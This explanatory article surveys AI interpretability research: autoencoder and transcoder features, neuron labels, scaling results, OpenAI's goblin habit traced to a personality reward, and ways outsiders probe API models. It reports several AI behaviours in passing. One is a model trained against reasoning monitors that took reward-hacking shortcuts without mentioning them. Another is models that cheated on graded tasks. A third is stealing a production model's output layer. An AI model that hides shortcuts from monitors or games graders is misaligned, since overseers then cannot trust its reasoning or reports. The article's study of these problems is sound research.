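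Labels are unreliable too. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku continues with the word "during", but no single feature was active on all of them, so a label such as "say 'during'" is too broad for any one feature. Even in addition, where they could check every case, they at first labeled some features as representing sums ending in 5 when those features represented only the pair 6 and 9. They expect labels to be worse in less orderly subjects.

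A cross-layer transcoder can also give a simple but wrong account of a model's mechanism. *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a one-week research project, tested one on a small logical task whose true circuit was known. The transcoder reproduced the behaviour but replaced a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step circuits. The penalty for active features can encourage this. Ameisen and colleagues describe a possible case in one of their own graphs, where a chain of repeated Copenhagen features collapsed into the first layer. This makes the graph easier to read but hides any back-and-forth between Copenhagen and Denmark features in later layers.

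Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations have replicated and extended the method, and Neuronpedia has published their work. But nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the experiments on Haiku, because the company has not released the model's weights. Lindsey and colleagues do not recommend relying on the method to certify a model as safe. It would have a significant chance of missing a dangerous mechanism, so failing to find one is only weak evidence that none exists.

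### Features in networks that have learned nothing

Experiments on networks with random weights raised doubts about how researchers judge features. These networks are untrained, so they contain no learned computation. Yet sparse autoencoders trained on them scored similarly to sparse autoencoders trained on trained networks on common aggregate measures, such as how well a short description predicts when a feature is active.

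One possible reason is that text already has a structure that autoencoders can pick up, and random weights largely preserve it. A feature for the word "Dallas" requires little from the network because the word is in the input, but a feature for the state that contains Dallas requires the network to have learned which state that is. The researchers who ran these experiments accept that some features in trained models clearly come from learned computation. But they argue that average scores often fail to show whether an autoencoder has found any such features, and they recommend comparisons with random networks as a check.

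The objection weakens the best Haiku examples less than the average scores that Ameisen and colleagues also report. A network with random weights does not answer "Austin", and replacing a feature in it would not produce "Sacramento". But a successful intervention is evidence only for the features it involves, and the researchers tested a tiny share of the 30 million features.

Confidence in autoencoders also fell for other reasons. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* (2026) recounts that different teams got different features from the same model, and that features that had seemed precise turned out to be vague. A feature thought to represent God, for example, might respond to any awe-inspiring text, or to text with no obvious connection to God. In practical tasks such as detecting lies, the features generally did no better than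 simpler methods.

### Back to the neurons

In 2026 several researchers argued that the field had abandoned neurons too early. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons are as sparse a set of building blocks as autoencoder features. They also built a method for tracing circuits directly through the neurons, which are part of the model itself, so it doesn't need a replacement that reconstructs them imperfectly.

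Ameisen and colleagues had compared neurons with transcoder features a year earlier and found the neurons substantially worse on every measure, although they noted that tracing circuits through neurons could still give useful insights. Both results can be right because the comparisons differed. Arora and colleagues compared neurons with sparse autoencoders, while Ameisen and colleagues compared them with transcoders and ignored any neuron whose activation fell below a threshold.

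Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, made a much broader claim in an October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. In it he rejects a view he had helped to establish. In 2020 he co-wrote a paper that presented a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 as a mixture of unrelated concepts, because it responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks the neuron responds to a V shape that both share. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it responds to pool tables but not to a dobermann's face.

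Similar cases occur in language models. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, quotes Cammarata's account of a neuron that responded mostly to "pr", but also to some Bengali text and to strings of encoded characters. When translated or decoded, these were "pr" words too. Cammarata argues that neurons usually acquire extra meanings by branching out from an existing one. A neuron for the letters "iy" came to respond to "diy" and then to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

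His figures are preliminary. He treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". In Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, he had managed to interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in the older GPT-2 XL. He now judges that about 70% of a random sample of 500 of its neurons have one main meaning.

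Mowshowitz warns against treating the change from 1.7% to 90% as a like-for-like improvement. The figures come from different models, and "one main job" allows for small offshoots. Neel Nanda, who led the modular addition study and now leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to Nanda.

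Less mixing in neurons would weaken one of the main reasons for believing in superposition, but neurons can also mix features without superposition. *Superposition Is Not Just Neuron Polysemanticity* explains that this can happen even when a network has enough room for all its features. Suppose one feature sets two neurons to 1 and 1, and another sets them to 1 and −1. The two directions are at right angles, so the features do not interfere, yet both neurons respond to both features.

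Even a correct label for each neuron would not explain what the neurons do together. The Hindustan Times article reports Nanda's example of a neuron for pointed objects that forms part of a plan to take over the world when it is active at the same time as a neuron for socks. The unexplained 2–4% could also matter, since it amounts to 20,000 to 40,000 of a million poles. Neurons are also only part of a language model. Labels for all of them would not explain how Haiku singled out 1945, because that step depended on attention, and they would not show which training data gave any neuron its function.

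## Do larger networks become harder to explain?

Researchers could explain almost all of the small modular addition network but only some of Claude 3.5 Haiku's answers. This suggests that networks get harder to explain as they grow, but the two projects also differed in their tasks, training data and methods. Experiments that apply one method to several networks are fairer comparisons, and their results are mixed.

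The answer depends partly on what "harder to explain" means. A larger network almost certainly contains more to explain in total. But the effort needed to explain a single behaviour, such as naming a state capital, depends on how many parts of the network are involved, and that number could stay small even in a huge network. The tools for explaining networks may also improve as models grow, because researchers now use language models to label features, and larger models may write better labels.

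### The usual expectation

Most researchers expect larger networks to be harder to explain. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), real behaviours involve many interacting circuits, and the experiments that test the role of each part scale poorly with model size. Singh (2026), in *Not All Attention Is Equal*, notes that a model with 70 billion weights has thousands of attention heads. Larger models may also have more redundancy. If several heads can do the same job, ablating (disabling) one changes little, so the experiment can miss its role. *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns that the gap between what models can do and how well people understand their workings may widen as models grow.

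An early test on a large model gave mixed results. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) applied methods from small models to Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind language model with 70 billion weights, to find out how it picks the letter of the right answer in a multiple-choice test. Chinchilla has 5,120 attention heads and 80 layers of hidden units, but 45 of these parts accounted for 80% of the direct effect in favour of the right letter. Copying the values of those 45 parts from one question into a run on another recovered almost all of the model's performance on the first question.

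Explaining what the parts computed was harder. Some heads attended to the right letter and copied it to the output, apparently by using its position in the list of answers. But when the researchers replaced A, B, C and D with random letters, this explanation accounted for only part of what the heads did. The researchers found the important parts despite the model's size, but did not fully understand them.

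### Pythia and Qwen2.5

*Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) argues that the design of a model's attention layers matters more than its size. For each token, an attention head computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of earlier tokens to set how much to draw on each one, then adds up their values in those proportions. In *multi-head attention*, every head has its own weights for all three. *Grouped-query attention* saves memory by having several heads share keys and values, though each head still has its own queries. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, has 28 query heads in each layer but four sets of keys and values, so seven heads share each set.

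Venkatesh compared three Pythia models, which use multi-head attention, with three Qwen2.5 models, which use grouped-query attention. One task was to complete a sentence such as "After Mary and John went to the store, John gave a mango to" with the right name. Another was to continue a random sequence of tokens that had appeared earlier in the text, and the last was to recall simple facts, such as the capital of France. Venkatesh disabled heads one after another, starting with the most important, and counted how many it took to cause 80% damage. The facts in this table are ones that all three models in a family knew:

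| Model | Names | Repeated sequence | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | Could not do the task | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

The number of ablations does not rise steadily with model size in either family, but the difference between the families is large on two of the three tasks. Some of the paper's figures conflict. The text reports eight ablations for Qwen2.5-0.5B on facts, but the table reports one. The text also gives a range of 4 to 135 for Pythia, but the table for names includes values as low as 2. The broad contrast holds with either set of figures.

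The counts can also depend heavily on the test. When Venkatesh used all the facts that Pythia-6.9B knew, including harder ones, the count fell from 93 to 4. The smallest Pythia has only 144 attention heads, so a count of 135 means that Venkatesh had to disable nearly all of them.

It is less clear that grouped-query attention causes the difference. As Venkatesh acknowledges, the two families also differ in training data, training recipe and how they split text into tokens. The prompts for the facts also differed, with Pythia completing sentences and Qwen2.5 answering questions. A proper test would compare matching models trained with and without grouped-query attention.

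The unit of counting also favours Qwen2.5. Disabling one shared set of values in Qwen2.5-7B affects seven query heads, so six ablations could affect up to 42, more than the 28 heads that Venkatesh disabled in Pythia-6.9B on the same task.

A small count isn't an explanation either. In the two larger Qwen2.5 models, the most important head for both names and facts was in the first layer. Every later layer builds on the first layer's output, so damage there could spoil many behaviours at once. Venkatesh found that disabling heads elsewhere did no comparable harm, which confirms that the models need this head. But the experiment doesn't show what the head computes, or how later layers turn its output into "Paris". Lieberum and colleagues had the most trouble with that kind of question in Chinchilla.

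### What people recognise in vision models

Another approach is to test whether people can tell what a unit in a network responds to. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) did this for nine image models with between 6.8 million and 89 million weights. Participants saw images that activated a unit strongly and images that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new images would activate it more. The researchers collected more than 130,000 answers and found no benefit from larger models or larger training sets. None of the models was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old.

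In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) found a flaw in this test. They repeated it for two of the nine models but replaced the strongly activating images with ones from the middle of the ranking, which carry almost no information about the unit. Participants should then have been right half the time, but they were right 60% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, probably because the weakly activating images helped them rule out the wrong answer. In the original study, participants were right 83% of the time for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32. Those scores are about 23 and 27 points above the new baselines, which puts ViT-B/32 ahead. The flaw makes small differences between the nine models hard to trust, though it doesn't show that scale helps.

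In a test by Colin and colleagues, some participants studied images that activated a feature, then clicked on the place in a new image where they expected it to be active. Others described the feature in their own words. Neither task offered a wrong answer to rule out. The analysis covered 377 participants and six vision transformers. Two had learned from labelled images, and the other four were *foundation models*, which developers train on broad data for many uses.

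All four foundation models did worse than the model of the same size trained on labelled images. That model scored 86 on the clicking test, where chance is 50, and the foundation models scored between 71 and about 80. DINOv2 had the lowest clicking score, yet participants were more confident in their descriptions of its features than of any other model's.

The researchers found no significant correlation between the models' interpretability and their performance on image tasks. With only six models, though, they could easily have missed one. Even a correlation of −0.77 between performance at outlining objects and one of the interpretability measures was not statistically significant. The best predictor of a readable feature was whether it responded to a small, well-defined area of the image.

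This study is mainly evidence about training, because five of the six models were about the same size. Only the two models trained on labelled images allowed a direct comparison of sizes. The larger one scored 86 on the clicking test and the smaller one 80.3, while descriptions of their features fitted the images about equally well.

In *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, Cedro and Chlebus (2026) tested a wider range of model sizes, from 7 million to 303 million weights. They used five methods to produce heatmaps of the parts of an image that influenced a model's decision, then checked whether the heatmaps matched regions people had marked as relevant. Larger models' heatmaps did not reliably match better. On X-rays of collapsed lungs, most models classified the images fairly well, but their heatmaps hardly overlapped with the marked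 areas.

A good explanation can still produce a poor match. A perfect heatmap of Pomerleau's steering network would have highlighted the grass and failed a test that expected the road. The marked areas in the lung images were also tiny, averaging 1.4% of the image, so a small error in position could ruin the score.

### Building models that are easier to read

Developers can also train models to be easier to understand. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models at OpenAI on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. The researchers then looked for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. These circuits had about a sixteenth as many connections as those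 in ordinary models with a similar training loss. The circuit for quotation marks had only nine connections.

The researchers used one explanation to predict a mistake. They had found that a model measured how deeply a list was nested by averaging a signal from opening brackets over all the preceding text. A longer list should therefore dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets, and it did. Longer lists also caused this mistake in ordinary models of similar ability.

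When Gao and colleagues made their models larger but kept the number of nonzero weights fixed, the models became both more capable and easier to interpret. A larger network therefore need not be harder to explain, as long as each part has few connections. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), researchers explained many of the nonzero weights one by one, which they could not do in ordinary models. But Gao and colleagues struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Weight-sparse models are also very inefficient to train and run, and Gao and colleagues doubt that they will ever match the most capable models.

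The company Guide Labs has tried a design that it could scale further. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights and a *concept module* just before the output. The module has more than 33,000 concepts with human-readable labels and three times as many unlabelled ones, which the model learns for itself. For each possible output token y, the score is

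score(y) = k · W(y) + u · W(y) + ε · W(y)

Here k is the combined signal from the labelled concepts, u is the signal from the unlabelled ones, ε is whatever the module failed to capture, and W(y) is the list of output weights for y. Because the parts add up, anyone with access to the model can calculate exactly how much each concept contributed to a word's score. For example, a concept that would add 4 to the score at full strength adds 2 when it is active at 0.5.

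The researchers trained smaller versions with amounts of computation that spanned a factor of about a thousand, and tracked four measures:

- how accurately the module detects labelled concepts in a text
- how little the labelled and unlabelled concepts overlap
- how much of the output comes from concepts, whether labelled or not
- how well the words that a concept promotes match its label

All four improved with more computation. Training directly targets the first three, so some improvement in them is unsurprising. The improvement in the match between words and labels is more informative because training doesn't directly reward it. Another language model rated this match on a scale from 1 to 5, and Steerling-8B scored 3.77, close to the 3.87 that the researchers had extrapolated from the smaller models.

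The extrapolation for overlap is less convincing. Lower is better on this measure, and Steerling-8B scored 1.55. A forecast based on computation alone was 2.16, so Madsen and colleagues count the result as better than expected. But their other forecast, which used model size and the amount of training data separately and fitted the smaller models better, was 0.62. The overlap had also risen sharply in the last third of the main training run, and there had been no sign of this in the smaller trials.

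About 88% of Steerling-8B's output came from concepts, but this figure includes the unlabelled ones. The module also explains only the last step, by showing which concepts led to a word. The transformer that activates those concepts is still a large network that nobody designed to be readable.

The concepts also did not always work as controls. After the main training run, the researchers tried to make the model write about chosen concepts, but many of the rarer ones never became active, however strongly the researchers steered the model toward them. They added practice at writing about chosen concepts to a later stage of training.

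The loss in ability seems modest. Steerling-8B came within roughly 10% of the average benchmark score of similarly sized open models, which used 2 to 16 times as much computation.

### Larger models as interpreters

A larger model may be better at helping to explain itself, even if there is more to explain. In *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can describe their own internal activity. They inserted a list of values from inside a model into a prompt in place of a word and asked the model what the "word" meant. Without preparation, the models gave fluent but mostly wrong answers. The researchers therefore used examples with known meanings to train a small *adapter*, which converts the values into a form the model can read. They left the model's own weights unchanged.

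They tried this on four Qwen-2.5 models with between 7 billion and 72 billion weights. The larger models were better at identifying the topic that a set of values stood for. They could simply have known more about the topics, so the researchers also asked each model to describe the topics directly without naming them. Performance on this comparison soon levelled off, while the descriptions of internal values kept improving and closed much of the gap.

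Larger models may also write better labels for features. To test a label, the researchers asked a model to write text that fitted it and checked whether the text activated the feature. In a Llama model with 70 billion weights, labels written with an adapter succeeded about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for the labels on which the adapter had trained. In a Llama model with 8 billion weights, the rates were 59% and 51%, though for a different set of features. For one feature, the original label, "The assistant should complete a code snippet", worked 2% of the time, while the adapter's label, which identified code that responds to events such as mouse clicks, worked every time.

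The method can also reveal steps that a model does not write down. When asked where the author of *The Republic* was born, the smaller Llama model answered "Athens" without mentioning Plato. For 91% of 500 such questions, at least one description contained the missing name. But even for questions where the method worked, only about 4% of the descriptions contained the name, so someone who did not already know it would have had to pick it out from many other suggestions.

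These descriptions differ from Haiku's account of how it added 36 and 59, because the adapter gives the model the internal values directly and researchers can test the result. Still, Pepper and colleagues warn that models might learn to describe themselves misleadingly. None of these experiments shows whether the tools are improving faster than the models' total complexity is growing.

### The sizes tested so far

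The image models in these studies had at most 303 million weights. Venkatesh's largest language models had about 7 billion and Steerling had 8 billion, while Lieberum and colleagues and Pepper and colleagues worked with models of 70 billion or slightly more. OpenAI's GPT-3 already had 175 billion in 2020, although newer models can do much more with fewer weights. Leading developers often keep the sizes of their current models secret, so outsiders cannot say exactly how the models in these studies compare in size with the most advanced ones.

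Results from smaller models may not carry over to larger ones, partly because some behaviours appear only at larger sizes. On the multiple-choice test that Lieberum and colleagues used, the 70-billion-weight Chinchilla chose the right letter 68% of the time. A version with 7 billion weights scored 26%, barely better than guessing, so it had no working circuit for the task to study.

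## A behaviour explained from training records: OpenAI's goblins

A developer can sometimes explain a model's behaviour from records of the model's training, without reading its weights. OpenAI did this when its models kept mentioning goblins. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a score the company had used to train a playful personality for ChatGPT.

### From a verbal tic to a personality setting

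In November 2025, users complained that the newly launched GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking the model for verbal tics. A safety researcher had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times and asked for the check to include them. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but the words were still not common enough to worry anyone. No test score or training measurement had changed suddenly either. Such a change would normally have helped OpenAI find the cause.

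A few months later GPT-5.4 brought a bigger increase, and this time OpenAI looked at where the goblins appeared. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and one option was "Nerdy". Its *system prompt*, the instructions the model receives before the user's message, asked for a playful, "unapologetically nerdy" mentor who undercuts pretension through language. Nerdy accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", which is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

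OpenAI suspected that the training behind the personality contributed to the goblin mentions. If the models had simply picked up a fashion from the internet, OpenAI would have expected the mentions to be spread more evenly. The system prompt was a better explanation, but only a partial one, because a third of the mentions came from responses that didn't use it and the habit seemed to grow with each new model.

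### The reward that favoured goblins

That training used *reinforcement learning*, in which a model produces many answers, a *reward* scores each one, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers often combine several rewards, such as one for correctness and another for style. OpenAI had kept outputs from this training, so it could check whether any of the rewards gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins.

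OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs from the same task that did not. Suppose two answers to a physics question mention goblins and score 0.8 and 0.7 on some reward, while two others do not and score 0.6 and 0.5. The answers with goblins score 0.2 higher on average, and the difficulty of the question can't be the reason because all four answer the same question. The reward that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It gave higher scores to the outputs with "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit, whereas a reward unaffected by these words would have done so in roughly half.

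A slight preference can have a large effect if training applies it often enough. If each round of training raised the odds of a goblin by 1%, the odds would be about 145 times higher after 500 rounds.

The comparison leaves some doubt about whether the reward favoured the goblins themselves or playfulness in general, since answers with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways. OpenAI describes the cause both ways, as high rewards for metaphors with creatures and as rewards for a playful style that happened to include them. Replacing the goblin in an answer with something duller and scoring the answer again would help to distinguish between these explanations, but OpenAI does not report such a test.

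### How the habit spread

The Nerdy reward applied only when the model was using the Nerdy prompt, so it did not directly explain the goblins elsewhere. OpenAI tracked how often the words appeared during training with and without the prompt, and found that the two rates rose by nearly the same proportion. For example, if mentions with the prompt had tripled from 1 in 100 answers to 3 in 100, mentions without it might have risen from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000. Both conditions used the same weights, and reinforcement learning does not guarantee that a behaviour stays in the setting where it was rewarded.

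A second route ran through *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Developers often use a model's own outputs as examples, and this can create a feedback loop:

1. The reward favours playful answers, some of which mention goblins.
2. The model mentions goblins more often in the outputs it produces during training.
3. Some of those outputs become examples for supervised fine-tuning.
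4. The model learns from the examples to mention goblins even more readily.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. Its fine-tuning data contained many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. A further search found mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it used "goblin" and "gremlin" more than GPT-5.4 did without that personality.

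This is good evidence that the habit had spread beyond the setting that produced it, though it doesn't show how much the fine-tuning examples contributed. OpenAI also changed the reward and the data together, so fewer goblins in later models would not show which change had helped more.

Repeating part of the training would give stronger evidence. Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team tried something similar with Gemini, applying Gemini's supervised fine-tuning to a model that had been through only *pretraining*, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. The team concluded that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties came from these two stages and not from reinforcement learning. This surprised the researchers, who do not extend the finding to other families of models. A habit in another company's model may therefore come from a different stage of training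 than the goblins in OpenAI's models did.

### An explanation without a mechanism

In Søgaard's terms, OpenAI's investigation reduced training-opacity by linking the goblin habit to a particular reward and to examples in the fine-tuning data. It did much less to reduce inference-opacity, because the published explanation relies on training records and usage data and does not describe anything inside the network. Readers cannot tell from it which features make GPT-5.5 choose a goblin for a particular metaphor, or whether the same circuit is active with and without the Nerdy prompt.

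By contrast, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced the features Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to add numbers, but they did not identify the training examples that produced those features.

OpenAI could fix the behaviour by removing a reward and filtering a dataset, without knowing which weights either had changed. Knowing how training produced a habit would be more useful for predicting where else it might appear, which is hard to predict from the reward alone. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* compares two experiments that had very different results. In 2025, Owain Evans and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code, and it began giving dangerous advice on unrelated subjects. In 2026, Anthropic researchers trained a version of Claude on tasks that encouraged cheating. It cheated on other graded tasks but otherwise behaved no worse than the regular model, unless the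 researchers made it look as if a grader was watching.

Researchers are trying to make such predictions with less guesswork. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. People have mostly debated this question qualitatively.

Developers can also combine evidence from a model's internal activity with evidence from its training data. Infobae's *Una IA que aprendió a hacer trampa* (2026) describes an early version of Claude that sometimes answered in Russian when people wrote in English. Anthropic used a tool that translates the model's internal activity into words, and found that the model had inferred from small clues, such as the word "vodka", that the user was a Russian speaker. The researchers then found that it had learned to make this inference from faulty training data, which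 paired questions translated into English with answers still in their original language.

### What users could see

Users could see the references to goblins well before OpenAI explained them. They could also have asked ChatGPT the same questions with and without the Nerdy personality and noticed the difference. But they could not see the reward, the scores it gave, or the copies of the model from different points in training. The fine-tuning data was also private, whereas anyone can search the training data of a fully open model.

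A further clue came from Codex, where OpenAI had added an instruction to keep GPT-5.5 from bringing up goblins. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that the instruction became public when OpenAI posted Codex files on the code-sharing site GitHub. The instruction appeared twice and banned talk of goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and other creatures unless it was "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request, as quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*.

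On 28 April, the day before OpenAI published its explanation, the AI commentator Ethan Mollick reasoned that system prompts are usually as short as possible, so the model would probably mention goblins a lot without the instruction. He is quoted in Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*. He was right about the behaviour, but nothing in the instruction linked it to a personality setting that OpenAI had retired the month before.

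OpenAI later published a command that starts Codex without the ban. The command lets users restore the references to goblins, but not examine what caused them. Similarly, a business that built a product on GPT-5.5 could write its own ban on goblins, but it had no way to find out what other habits the same reward had encouraged.

Outsiders therefore have to take the 76.2% figure on trust. OpenAI had little reason to hide the cause of a harmless, funny habit, and it admits that it unknowingly rewarded mentions of the creatures. A company's account of behaviour that could lead to lawsuits would deserve more suspicion.

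Goblins were also unusually easy to investigate, because the word is rare in ordinary answers, looks odd when it appears, and is easy for a computer to count. Even so, the first check included goblins only because one researcher had happened to notice a few. If a reward made a model slightly too agreeable, or slightly too likely to recommend one kind of investment, investigators would have no single word to search for. The case shows that training records can explain a habit once someone has noticed it, but it gives no estimate of how many habits go unnoticed.

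### A penalty on written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor this text for signs of misbehaviour. It seems to be the easiest explanation of a model's behaviour to obtain, because anyone with access to the text can read it. How much it can be trusted depends partly on whether training has rewarded or penalised its contents.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives an example. In one training run, a penalty for *reward hacking* was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means taking shortcuts to get a high score without properly doing the task. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

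The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. Signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26% during training. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same proportion, every 100 at the start became 126 at the end, and the number that the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from about 11 to about 46. Someone who only searched the reasoning for mentions of shortcuts would have concluded that the model was becoming more honest.

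For comparison, Google also did a similar run in which the scoring process no longer had access to the model's reasoning. The amount of talk about shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop, although two small runs are not enough to tell how large the effect would be in a leading model.

Google's stated policy is to avoid training directly against the monitors that read its models' reasoning. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Mowshowitz quotes the policy and thinks the training practices Google describes have so far been too weak to do much damage to this kind of monitoring. He adds that monitoring is getting harder for other reasons, including models' growing ability to solve problems without writing out the steps.

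OpenAI has had a similar accident, with a less worrying result. It discovered that it had graded some models' written reasoning (their *chain of thought*, or CoT) during reinforcement learning, investigated, and concluded that this was unlikely to have made the reasoning much less useful for monitoring. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* is an outside assessment of OpenAI's evidence. The reviewer judged that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the accident would otherwise have caused.

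Such an accident therefore doesn't always make a model's reasoning misleading, but a reader can't tell from the text alone whether it has. Google could detect the silent shortcuts because it examined the solutions as well as the reasoning, and it could connect them to the penalty because it had the training records. A reader with only the reasoning would have seen fewer admissions and no sign that a penalty had caused the decline.

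## What outsiders learn from an API, from weights and from an open training run

Outsiders have only what a developer releases, from API access to a fully open model. In September 2026 the company Gensyn went further with Open-1B, a small language model whose training anyone can repeat step by step and check to the last digit.

### Which model is answering?

People with API access can test how a model behaves, but they cannot see which model produced an answer. A company that resells access to someone else's model could quietly substitute a cheaper one.

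*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang et al., 2026) tested for such substitution in "shadow APIs". These resellers offer leading models in countries where the developers do not sell them, and they do not document where the answers come from. The study found 17 of these services, which researchers had used in 187 academic papers.

The team tested eight models from each of three popular resellers. A fingerprinting program sent each model a fixed set of questions and compared the answers with those of known models. In 11 of the 24 cases, the answers looked like those of a different model from the one advertised. At two resellers, for example, "GPT-5" most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model.

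In a trial with known models, the program wrongly flagged honest services 3% of the time and missed substitutions 5% of the time. A mismatch is therefore good evidence of substitution but not proof, and it does not show that a reseller meant to deceive. A match offers little reassurance. All three resellers' versions of Gemini-2.5-flash matched its fingerprint, yet they answered only about 37% of a set of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84% for Google's own API. The researchers could not establish why.

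A reseller might also use the cheaper model for only some requests. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test for this that needs only the text of the answers. The auditor runs the claimed model on their own computer and calculates how improbable each answer is for that model. If the model's own answers would have an average improbability score of 45, with a standard deviation of 4, an answer that scores 60 is 3.75 standard deviations above the average. The test counts every answer more than 3 standard deviations above the average. Honest providers use different settings, such as how much randomness they allow, so the test first adjusts for these. It then raises an alarm only if the count is higher than honest settings would explain.

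With 200 requests, which cost less than 16 cents, the test could detect that one answer in ten came from a substitute model. It did so at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. In one of the other three, where the substitute was the previous version of the same model, it never did.

This test requires the weights of the claimed model, so customers cannot use it on a closed model. Simpler tests are easy to defeat. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that asking a model for its name reveals at most its family, and that a hidden instruction to give another name often works. The classifiers they trained did no better than chance at distinguishing a model's answers from those of a *quantized* copy, which stores the weights with fewer digits to save money.

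### What output scores reveal

A language model scores every token in its vocabulary before choosing one, and some APIs show users the probabilities of the top few. Those probabilities contain information about the size of the network.

In its last step, the model turns a list of d internal values into one score per token. The number d is the network's *hidden width*, and it is usually much smaller than the vocabulary. Suppose that d is 2 and that there are three tokens, whose scores are the first internal value, the second, and the sum of the two. Three prompts might then give these scores:

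| Prompt | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Second | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Third | 4 | 6 | 10 |

The third row is twice the first plus the second. Every later row will also be a combination of the first two, because all the rows lie in the same plane. In general, the outputs of a network with hidden width d lie in a space of at most d dimensions, however large the vocabulary is. An outsider can collect lists of scores until new ones are combinations of the old, then count the independent lists.

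Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used this to measure commercial models. OpenAI's API showed only the top five probabilities, but it also let users raise the scores of chosen tokens. The researchers reconstructed the full list by pushing four new tokens at a time into the top five. They measured widths of 1,024 and 2,048 for two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage. For less than $20, they also recovered the last layer of weights in both models, up to an unknown change of coordinates. They measured the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo too, but OpenAI asked them not to publish it. They saw no obvious way to extend the method to earlier layers.

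OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to make this harder or more expensive. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) reports that by October 2025, OpenAI was the only major commercial provider that still gave access to token probabilities, and only for a handful of models.

These restrictions also disadvantage customers. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024) points out that the space in which a model's outputs lie can serve as its signature, which customers could use to check which model they are getting and to notice some kinds of update. Hiding the scores protects providers' secrets but takes away one of the better tests for model substitution.

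### What open weights add

Anyone who downloads a model's weights and runs them knows which model is answering. They can also ablate parts of it, as Venkatesh did with Pythia and Qwen2.5, or retrain it for new purposes, including harmful ones.

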